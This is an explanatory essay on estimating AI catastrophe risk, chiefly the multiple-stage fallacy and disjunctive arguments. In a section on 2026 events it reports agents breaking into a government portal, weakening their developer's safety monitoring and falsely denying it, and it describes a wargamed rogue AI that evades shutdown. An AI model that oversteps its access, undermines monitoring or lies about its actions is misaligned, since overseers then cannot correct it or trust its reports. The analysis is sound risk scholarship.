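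Titotal has suggested why such failures might be more common than Soares expects. A misaligned system that waits for the perfect moment risks being overtaken by a more capable one with different aims, so it may rebel early, with a poor chance of success, and alert people to the danger. One commenter replied that the warning would make little difference, because we would probably be doomed anyway if the next systems were misaligned, and would have been fine without it if they were aligned. That is true only if people have no time to affect the next systems. With a few years' warning, they might be able to make them safer.

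Carlsmith himself warns against relying on early failures. Training an AI not to lie may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what they can get away with, so people may see fewer failures even if alignment has not improved. Some developers may also go ahead despite the warnings, because they disagree about the danger or are willing to take the risk.

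People could also respond in the wrong way. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington in which AI experts and former officials acted out a crisis. An AI openly went rogue, and the players agreed to shut it down internationally, even unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent system was hiding on a handful of computers. The players mostly agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone in the end.

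The exercise shows what a group of well-informed people found plausible, which is not strong evidence of what would happen. But it reveals a difficulty with correction. The players had switched off the AI systems that might have fought the rogue one. Leaving those systems running would have meant trusting them, and perhaps giving them great freedom to act at superhuman speed. That could be a serious mistake if they had the same fault as the rogue one.

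### Correction in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one case from June, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and nobody told the government until September. Australia's prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported.

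Four days later, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

These cases are partly encouraging, since none of the agents is known to have gained lasting power and the company found out what they had done. But a list of published cases can include only the failures that somebody noticed. The three-month delay in the Medicare case would also be a serious problem with a more capable system. And some of the agents weakened their own monitoring, which a developer needs in order to correct them.

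The evaluation group METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic had said that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

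If METR is right, one reckless developer was probably not enough in the summer of 2026, because a careless company with a model no better than Anthropic's would have run into the same limits. But those limits protect us only until the models improve. Neither METR's review nor OpenAI's cases give us much reason to think developers could correct a system capable enough to resist them.

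## Does multiplying many stages push an estimate too low?

The multiple-stage fallacy is a separate objection to estimates like Carlsmith's and does not depend on the number of developers. Yudkowsky described it in a March 2016 Facebook post, warning that multiplying the probabilities of enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%.

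When Yudkowsky wrote his post, Trump had got through four of the six stages. At 50% for each of the other two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%. Prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

### How the factors go wrong

Yudkowsky thinks the main mistake is failing to use conditional probabilities. When Silver estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates in spring 2016, he probably pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fade. He should have pictured a Trump who had already won the early contests. Knowing to do this may not be enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

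Suppose that in August 2015 we thought there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptionally effective campaigner, who would have a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise, he would have a 40% chance at each stage. Taken alone, each stage has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%, as Silver said. But each stage Trump passes makes it more likely that he is the effective campaigner, which raises his chance of passing the next one.

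| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages | Running product | Running product at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 2% |

The total is 11%, seven times Silver's figure. Once Trump has passed four stages, the model gives him a 72% chance of passing the last two. (That is very close to the market's 74%, but we chose the inputs for illustration and the match is partly luck.)

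People also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. Yudkowsky calculated that the market's 74% implied roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, which would have sounded overconfident from a lone forecaster. He thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid such numbers. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how slight underestimates compound. If the right figure for each of ten stages is 95%, the product is 60%, but a cautious person who says 85% each time gets 20%. Because each added stage lowers the product, someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

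Finally, the outcome may not require every stage on the list. Yudkowsky did not think this problem had affected Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

The Trump example is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky chose this forecast after it had started to go wrong. The market price is stronger evidence, because it tests the later probabilities in the situation they were meant for. But the bettors also knew how Trump had won his early contests and how badly his rivals were doing. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might pass four stages, including barely passing some of them. The right probability for the last two stages was probably below 74%, though well above 25%.

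Silver could have noticed the problem without hindsight. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, objects that every candidate faces difficulties, so treating them all this way gives inconsistent numbers. Seventeen well-known Republicans were running. If each had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only 27%, when they should have added up to about 100% because somebody had to be nominated.

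Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider), but in May 2016 he also defended his early scepticism as fair (The Washington Times, 2016). He could be right about both, since even the 11% in our model is a sceptical forecast.

### Soares's 1 in 2^n

Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each stage will give it roughly 50%, so n stages push the answer towards 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Three stages give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-stage format.

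Carlsmith's figures allow a partial check. His six credences have a geometric mean of 61%, so six premises at 61% each would give the same product. If he gave about 61% to any premise, his three-premise version would have come out at about 23%. He used lower credences in that version and again got about 5%, so he was not simply giving every premise a similar number. However, he says he tried to keep the versions consistent, so the shorter one may repeat an error from the longer one.

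Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, which suggests that the format can affect even someone who is watching for it. He took the gap as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

He thinks the probabilities of later stages should become so high that splitting them further would hardly lower the total. If the first few stages on someone's list have already happened, the thinking behind the list was probably at least partly right, so the remaining stages deserve more trust.

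He also wanted forecasters to write a conjunctive account of survival. For example, he supposed that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Probabilities that look equally modest can therefore give 5% or 77.5% for roughly the same event, depending on whether catastrophe or survival has to meet all the conditions.

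Carlsmith found this helpful but denied that survival requires all three. We might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Soares's list therefore leaves out other routes to survival, which is the fault Yudkowsky described. Someone using the list would have to estimate the chance of survival when one or more conditions fail, and add that in.

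### In defence of stages

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" can mislead, because the multiplication rule holds for any number of stages. Any mistakes are in the probabilities being multiplied. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name lets critics dismiss an estimate for having several stages without showing which of its numbers is wrong.

The commenter was thinking of Yudkowsky's criticism of Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had estimated the chance that cryonics would work. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.) Yudkowsky called Kaufman's list of things that could go wrong an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

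Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made all his probabilities conditional and had said so in a footnote. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics organisation would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would be too expensive, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

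He had left out other routes on purpose, since he saw only one likely way for cryonics to work. He gave thawing and repairing the body, instead of scanning the brain, less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he conceded that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together came to 75%.

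That answers the charge that he ignored conditioning, but he may still have done too little of it. Another commenter noted that Kaufman gave about a 3% chance that everything needed to get and keep a person frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large, successful industry. That would improve nearly all the remaining odds, and it is hard to adjust about 30 probabilities for every such possibility. Kaufman agreed that this is a weakness of the method.

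He still thinks the approach is good in general. Companies use it to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, by estimating the share who go on from each step to the next. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a company can measure what share of the people who reach the third step go on to the fourth. Nobody has such data on worlds where Carlsmith's premises hold up to the third, so anyone estimating the probability of the fourth has to imagine those worlds.

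A third commenter, who had competed in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments, recalled that the best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, and those forecasters mostly answered questions about the near future and soon found out how they had done. Still, it counts against the idea that multiplying stages is bad in itself.

Carlsmith's main reply to Soares was that some claims really are conjunctive. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, the right approach is to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. A forecast of exactly how some technology will develop over the next five years may be a less obvious example. Carlsmith felt this to some extent about his own subject, which seemed to him "a very specific way things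 could go".

Merging the premises is also risky, because a short argument can make it easy to overlook how many things it requires. Carlsmith pointed out that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Someone who answers "Will AI disempower humanity by 2070?" in a single step still has to consider whether the systems will exist, whether they will be misaligned and whether anyone will stop them, but does so without writing the numbers down. Carlsmith thought that three premises were close to the minimum, and that people could reasonably have separate doubts about each.

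His remedy is to identify what makes the stages correlated and make it a premise. In Silver's case, that might have been "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner", which is what our model did. For AI, he suggested very fast progress, a generally incompetent society, or Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". The last suggestion is more serious than it sounds. Carlsmith saw no reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when advanced AI arrives, but if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about several separate questions, that would be a reason to trust him on the next.

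### What reviewers' answers have in common

AronT, a writer on LessWrong, developed that idea in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) by calculating correlations between the probabilities that about a dozen reviewers of Carlsmith's report had given to its different premises. Most were positive, so reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others.

AronT suggests this comes from general beliefs that affect several answers at once. A reviewer who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps may think both that alignment will be hard (premise 3) and that a misaligned system could take over (premise 5). A reviewer who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives may give high figures for premises 2 and 4.

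The sample is tiny, and AronT says to put almost no trust in it. The analysis left out one reviewer and had to spread Soares's three answers over six premises. The correlations also overlap, because each premise appears in several of them. Even a large sample would show only that reviewers' answers to different premises are correlated, not that any one reviewer had conditioned badly, since someone can be consistently pessimistic and still get every conditional probability right.

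The pattern matters most to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose one reviewer gives all six premises 90%, another gives them all 50%, and the reader trusts both equally. Averaging their answers premise by premise gives 70% each time, for a total of 12%. But the first reviewer's total is 53% and the second's is 1.6%, so the reader's estimate should be the average of those totals, 27%. The premise-by-premise method gives less than half of that because it keeps weighting the reviewers equally, when each premise that comes true should shift the reader's trust towards the first reviewer.

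According to AronT, this shift is where people most often go wrong. They usually make these estimates because somebody else disagrees with them, so each premise that turns out true is evidence for the other person's whole way of thinking. A trader who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday will hesitate to bet against Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four bets were unrelated. AronT also cites a mathematical result that an idealised reasoner learns to trust a simple process once enough of that process's statements have proved correct. But the result describes what happens in the long run, and Carlsmith's argument has only six premises.

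AronT thinks missed routes matter much less than poor conditioning, because most ways to reach the catastrophe in Carlsmith's case make the premises true. The main exception AronT allows is a world in which every individual system is aligned but large networks of them get out of control. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two for missed routes, which fits this view, while poor conditioning could change his total by a factor of several.

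### Evidence from experiments

Most of the evidence above consists of a single forecast, a few people's estimates and some plausible psychology. AronT had seen several claims that multiplying stages gives estimates that are too low in practice, but no good evidence for them. The best-known experiments on combined events seem to suggest the opposite.

In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. The single draw is the better bet, because it has a 50% chance of winning and the seven draws have about a 48% chance (0.9⁷). Most people preferred the seven draws, and they seemed to start from the 90% and not lower it enough.

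Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found something similar among professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%, because the invasion gave people a story in which the suspension made sense.

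These results are a reason to distrust a vivid account of how AI takes over. But they don't refute Yudkowsky, because the people in these experiments judged a combination as a whole. Anyone who had multiplied the probabilities in Bar-Hillel's experiment would have got the right answer. The experiments therefore support writing the stages down, but they didn't test whether people then give each stage too low a probability.

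Another experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's worry. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, the figures added up to 73%. Listing the ways something could happen made it seem more likely. A staged estimate likewise lists ways the outcome might be prevented, so it could make prevention seem more likely than it is.

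Both biases could affect the same forecast. A good story leads people to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events, while a list of obstacles leads them to underestimate it. A better test would have many forecasters answer the same questions with and without stages, then score their answers against what happened.

### A ten-stage forecast for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made an unusually clear forecast of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest in June 2023. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour for the work of one person. The probability they gave each stage is conditional on the stages before it.

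| Stage, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.7% |
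| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten factors would almost inevitably give a low number. They kept the stages general to avoid excluding other routes to transformative AGI. They also conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, which did not always raise their figures. A world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but it would also face a higher risk of war and heavy regulation. Proper conditioning can therefore lower an estimate, even though it raises the one in the Trump example.

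A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asked what its 60% probability for algorithms covered. The essay supported that figure with evidence about how complicated projects go wrong in practice, but later stages lowered the total again for algorithms that were too slow. If the 60% already allowed for practical failures, multiplying by the later stages would count some of them twice.

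A reply defending the forecast addressed a different complaint, that AGI itself would speed up the building of chip factories and power plants. If training the first AGI takes enormous computing power, that AGI can't help build the hardware needed to train it. The forecast could condition only on AGI's predecessors, such as narrower AI or human-level AI that was too expensive for most work. This is a good answer for the first AGI, but a weaker one for the years between its arrival and 2043.

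By December 2026, three and a half years into the forecast period, some of the stages looked more likely. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Legg's bar is lower than the paper's, but the paper's 60% chance of the algorithms being developed by 2043 now seems too low.

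The 46% estimate for chips and power is probably too low as well. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. The Next Web reported that month that five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, much of it on data centres. Success at this stage is also linked to success with algorithms, because investors pay for chips and power when they see that the algorithms work.

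The cost stage is harder to judge. OpenAI now offers personal agents to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune, so AI already does some kinds of work for far less than $25 an hour. But the forecast was about a system that can do nearly everything, and a job that needs 10,000 agents may still be expensive. Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence that robots will be cheap. None of the dangers at the end of the list had derailed AI by the end of 2026, but the forecast period still had 17 years left.

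Raising the probability for algorithms to 95% and for chips and power to 80% brings the total to only 1.1%. If the cost stage also rises from 16% to 80%, the total is 5.5%. With all five technical stages at 90%, the total is 22%, and if all five were certain, the five possible derailments would still hold it to 38%. Events since 2023 have therefore weakened the claim of "under 1%" without settling it. To justify a much higher figure, a critic has to argue for higher probabilities on running costs, robots and how fast AI learns, because a general objection to multiplying doesn't address them.

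### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The same dispute arose over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He reached that figure by listing five things that might prevent that outcome.

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Catastrophe still possible |
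|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them aligned | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even a superintelligence can't defeat everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because he had conditioned each probability on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump would very likely pass the remaining stages if he passed the first three, whereas everyone's death would be far from certain even with a misaligned superintelligence.

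Max Harms replied at length in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He researches alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Some of his objections are to the method and would apply even to someone who shared the blogger's hopes for alignment.

The blogger had appealed to the "outside view", which means judging a case by how things generally go instead of by its details, and said that on this view there was considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Harms replied that this is exactly how the fallacy works. Suppose we divide the next hundred years into single years and give humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The chance that it kills everyone within the century is then 63%. Vague uncertainty at every step can make either outcome look likely, depending on how we divide up the question.

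Harms also found double counting. The third row of the table applies only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet the blogger's reasons for optimism there included steering AI systems with reinforcement learning and training them in many environments, which are parts of ordinary training. Correcting this overlap could raise his total from 2.6% to at most 8.6%, which is what it would be if the third row added no protection beyond the second.

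Harms's other objections to the method are that the list of stages leaves out some routes, and that he would divide it differently. People might misuse an aligned superintelligence, a risk the blogger separately put at about 8%, or AI systems might gradually push humans aside without a takeover. Harms would use only two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things go well if they do. Merging the stages changes nothing by itself, because the blogger's figures still multiply to 2.6%. It would help only if the blogger then noticed that he had used the same reasons twice.

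Harms uses many stages himself when he disputes the 60% estimate for a shutdown. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites the blogger's own arithmetic, that five steps at 80% come to about one in three. To get 60%, each step would need about 90%. This is a fair use of the method, but it has the same weakness, because a world that had already recognised the danger and fought off an AI would be much more likely to ban the technology.

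The largest disagreements are about facts. Harms doubts that training on human ratings can make an AI aligned, because it rewards telling people what they want to hear, and he cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after such training. He thinks the blogger underestimates how hard it is to read an AI's aims from its internal workings. He points out that many countries kept their nuclear power stations after Chernobyl, and he expects governments to respond to an AI disaster by racing to build their own systems. He also thinks a superintelligence could win with ordinary means, such as money, human helpers and armed robots.

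Each of these points would matter just as much in an estimate with only one step, so none of them is about multiplication. Harms later conceded part of the argument about training. A commenter told him that the blogger had used the term for training on human ratings as shorthand for current alignment methods in general, and the blogger confirmed this.

Harms and the blogger disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Harms says that anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5%, given that someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. He also says that the book holds out hope for a ban, so someone whose low estimate relies on a ban partly agrees with the book. On the blogger's figures, if somebody builds superintelligence and nobody shuts it down, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%.

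## Does calling catastrophe disjunctive count the same routes twice?

Multiplying many moderate probabilities can make either survival or catastrophe look unlikely. Soares and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call catastrophe disjunctive because they think many separate things must go right for people to survive advanced AI, and any one failure could doom us. But if those failures mostly occur in the same futures, treating each one as an additional danger counts those futures more than once.

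### Sixteen requirements for survival

Soares wrote *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) because some readers thought he was predicting a narrow and unusual kind of disaster. He thinks most possible futures are disastrous, and puts the chance that misaligned AGI ruins ours within our lifetimes at more than 90%. His model, which he calls very rough, has three groups of requirements for avoiding ruin.

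The world's situation has to be favourable. There must be some way to use an early AGI to stop anyone from destroying the world, a leading organisation must know about it and accept it, and governments must not get in the way. The organisation also needs enough time, which Soares thinks very likely means that nobody else can build AGI for several years, or that everyone who can is very cautious. A single reckless developer could therefore make this requirement fail.

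Researchers also have to solve technical alignment. They must notice every lethal problem in time to deal with it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.

Finally, managers at the leading organisations must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and their staff must notice warning signs. The organisations must also avoid leaking the technology or splitting into rival groups.

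The list has sixteen requirements, and Soares says it is incomplete. He gives no probabilities for them, but even if each requirement is likely to hold, all sixteen together may be unlikely to. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance, the chance of all sixteen holding would be about 19%. At 80% each, it would be about 3%.

Soares had discussed this effect a year earlier, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If survival requires only one of six steps to fail, and each step is a coin toss, the chance of survival is 63 in 64. He was therefore not reassured that Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe became a 95% chance of survival when Carlsmith reworded his premises, so he offered his three conditions for survival: enough time (50%), a fairly easy problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%).

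The product of those three figures, 22.5%, is the chance that all three conditions hold if the conditions are unrelated, or if the second and third figures already assume that the earlier conditions hold. If the conditions are related and each figure was estimated separately, that chance could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

Out of 100 equally likely futures, the three conditions would fail in 50, 25 and 40 respectively. Those numbers add up to 115, so the failures could cover all 100 futures, leaving none in which all three conditions hold. At the other extreme, the 25 and the 40 could all fall among the 50 futures in which people run out of time, and all three conditions would hold in the other 50.

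Carlsmith replies that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold, which can raise the figure further. If they had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, their total chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.20 × 77.5%, or 38%.

Soares partly accepts this point in his 2022 model. He says a good enough technical solution might make up for badly run teams or poor cooperation between countries. People might also avoid the alignment problem, for example by copying human brains into software before anyone builds AGI, though he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of.

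### The competence premise

Soares expects readers to accuse him of the "dual fallacy" of multiplying the requirements for survival as if they were unrelated, after warning others not to do this with the requirements for catastrophe. He agrees that the requirements for survival are related, mainly through humanity's general competence. A world that meets one is more likely to meet the others, so survival is more likely than the product suggests. He adds that listing more requirements can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

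Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet every requirement. Otherwise, humanity has a 70% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. The overall chance of meeting any given requirement is then 73% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70).

| Requirements | Chance of survival | Product of the separate 73% chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 3 | 41% | 39% |
| 6 | 21% | 15% |
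| 16 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 32 | 10% | 0.004% |

With sixteen requirements, the simple product is about a sixteenth of the correct figure. The chance of survival never falls below 10%, however many requirements are on the list.

This answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on one premise. If we raise the chance that humanity is competent from 10% to 40%, the chance of survival never falls below 40%. To be more than 90% sure of catastrophe in this model, you have to put the chance of competence below 10%, and adding more routes to catastrophe gives you no reason to do that.

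A long list is still a good reason to doubt that luck will save an incompetent world. Such a world has a 34% chance of meeting three requirements by luck, but only a 0.3% chance of meeting sixteen.

Soares more or less says this himself. He writes that his whole argument could fail only if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. His main evidence that this won't happen is the American response to COVID-19, in which he says the federal government banned private testing, told people not to use protective equipment, and confiscated equipment that states had bought. He also thinks that few AI researchers work on alignment, and that most of those who do aren't trying to solve the lethal problems.

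One critic replied that Soares had stated what he believes must go right without showing that all of it is necessary. The critic also expected the US Department of Defense to handle threats from AGI, and considered it much more competent than the agencies that dealt with the pandemic. The federal government's pandemic record is mixed, since it also helped fund vaccines that arrived in under a year.

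If competence varies this much from task to task, Soares's evidence is a weaker guide to how governments would handle AGI. But success at one requirement would also be weaker evidence of success at another, so the true chance of survival would be closer to the product of the separate probabilities. Someone who rejects Soares's premise for this reason therefore can't also assume that the requirements are correlated strongly enough to put the chance of survival well above that product.

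Soares gives another reason to distrust hopeful numbers. He says technical people can see how badly the technical work is going but imagine that policymakers have things under control, while policymakers imagine that technical people do. If he is right, people's estimates may be most optimistic on the subjects they know least about.

Carlsmith had suggested an even shorter argument in the 2021 comments. It uses two estimates, how likely AGI is by 2070 and how likely Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are to be right that AGI would probably mean doom. This handles the correlations well, but it replaces nearly all the evidence about AI with a judgement about how far to trust a few people.

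### Adding up routes to catastrophe

Critics can also argue that catastrophe is disjunctive by listing ways it could happen. Suppose there are four routes, each with a 20% chance.

| Relation between the routes | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 80% |
| They are independent | 59% |
| They all happen in the same futures | 20% |

However the events are related, the chance that at least one happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely event or higher than the sum of all the chances. We can therefore conclude from the four probabilities alone only that the total chance is between 20% and 80%.

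To avoid counting a future twice, we should add each route's chance only in the futures that the earlier routes have left intact:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

If a second route to catastrophe has a 20% chance, but three-quarters of that chance falls in futures where the first route has already caused a catastrophe, the second route adds only 5 percentage points to the total risk.

A total can be too high even when no two routes overlap. The Effective Altruism Forum post that explained how slight underestimates compound across stages also describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone slightly overestimates the chances of many separate routes and adds them up to get a very large number. If ten routes that can't happen together each have a 3% chance, the total is 30%. If we guess 5% for each, we overestimate each route by only two points, but the total rises to 50%.

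The post's author rarely sees people do this sum. More often, someone says the case for an outcome is disjunctive and leaves the inflated total implicit, which makes the mistake harder to catch. The author doesn't think every disjunctive argument is wrong. The fallacy occurs only when people overestimate the probabilities of the routes, and a critic has to show that they did.

Overlap is the more serious problem for Soares. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that several of Soares's scenarios rely on the belief that alignment is hard, which makes the argument "less disjunctive than it might seem". Byrnes himself thinks alignment is very hard, and he found the same hidden assumption in his own essay about defending the world against out-of-control AGI.

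For example, a reckless company might deploy a misaligned system, a government might do so to beat a rival, thieves might run a stolen copy, or a careful company might make a mistake. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each route independently has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if it isn't, none does. Each route then has a 20% chance overall of ending in catastrophe, but the chance that at least one does is only about 25%, and a fifth route would add almost nothing. The difficulty of alignment makes these routes correlated, just as it does the failures of different developers.

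To get above 25%, a critic has to argue either that alignment is more likely to be hard or that catastrophe could happen even if it isn't. Byrnes mentions that some people expect disaster even if alignment is manageable, because humans may gradually lose influence or because attack may be easier than defence.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a smaller claim with the same structure. It argues that AGI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering, and calls this claim disjunctive because any one of several advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would be enough. This is a good reply to someone who doubts one particular advantage, but a weaker one to someone who thinks slow experiments limit science more than slow thinking does, because that doubt applies to most of the advantages at once.

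Some routes to catastrophe are less likely to occur together than they would be if they were independent. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that measures against one disaster can make another more likely. If governments restrict access to powerful AI, reckless groups will find it harder to use, but the people who still have access may gain too much power. Distributing AI widely reduces the risk of concentrated power but can increase the risk from reckless groups.

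Suppose the world is equally likely to choose tight restrictions or wide access. Under tight restrictions, there is a 5% chance that a reckless group causes a catastrophe and a 35% chance that the people in control do. Under wide access, the two figures swap. Each danger has a 20% chance overall, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 36%. If they are instead independent only once the policy is fixed, the chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.65, or 38%. The effect is small in this example, and Carlsmith's estimate excludes deliberate seizures of power by people. But we can't assume that routes always overlap more than independent ones would.

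### What longer lists do to people's estimates

People tend to judge an outcome more likely when they see more ways it could happen. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, using diagrams of why a car might not start. The full diagram had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems".

Fischhoff and colleagues asked experienced mechanics to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and say how many belonged under each branch of a diagram. Another group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches missing. The cars from those branches should have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics noticed even less of what was missing. The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented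 it as two branches.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) considers three explanations for the missing cars. People may be unable to think of causes the diagram omits, be unsure which category a cause belongs in, or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. All three could plausibly affect someone reading an expert's list of ways AI might go wrong.

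Tversky and Koehler's 1994 study of causes of death was part of *Support Theory*, which proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. An outcome seems more likely when it is described in more detail, and less likely when the alternative is.

One possible explanation is that people take a longer list as a hint from the researchers that the outcome is likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by using the last digit of each person's phone number to choose the question, so someone whose number ended in 3 estimated the percentage of couples with three children. The digit gave no hint about family size, yet the average answers for all the digits added up to more than 100%.

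These results support the worry about disjunctive arguments, but they apply equally to lists of reasons for hope. In 1995 the physician Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found that listing the ways a patient might survive makes survival seem more likely. Some AI researchers argue that pessimists must rule out every approach to alignment that anyone might try in the coming decades, because only one has to work. A long list of approaches could inflate these researchers' optimism in the same way.

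The experiments also don't show that a longer list gives a worse answer. In the study of deaths, the longer list raised people's estimates and made them more accurate, because about nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes. The mechanics who saw the shorter diagram probably gave too little weight to the causes it left out.

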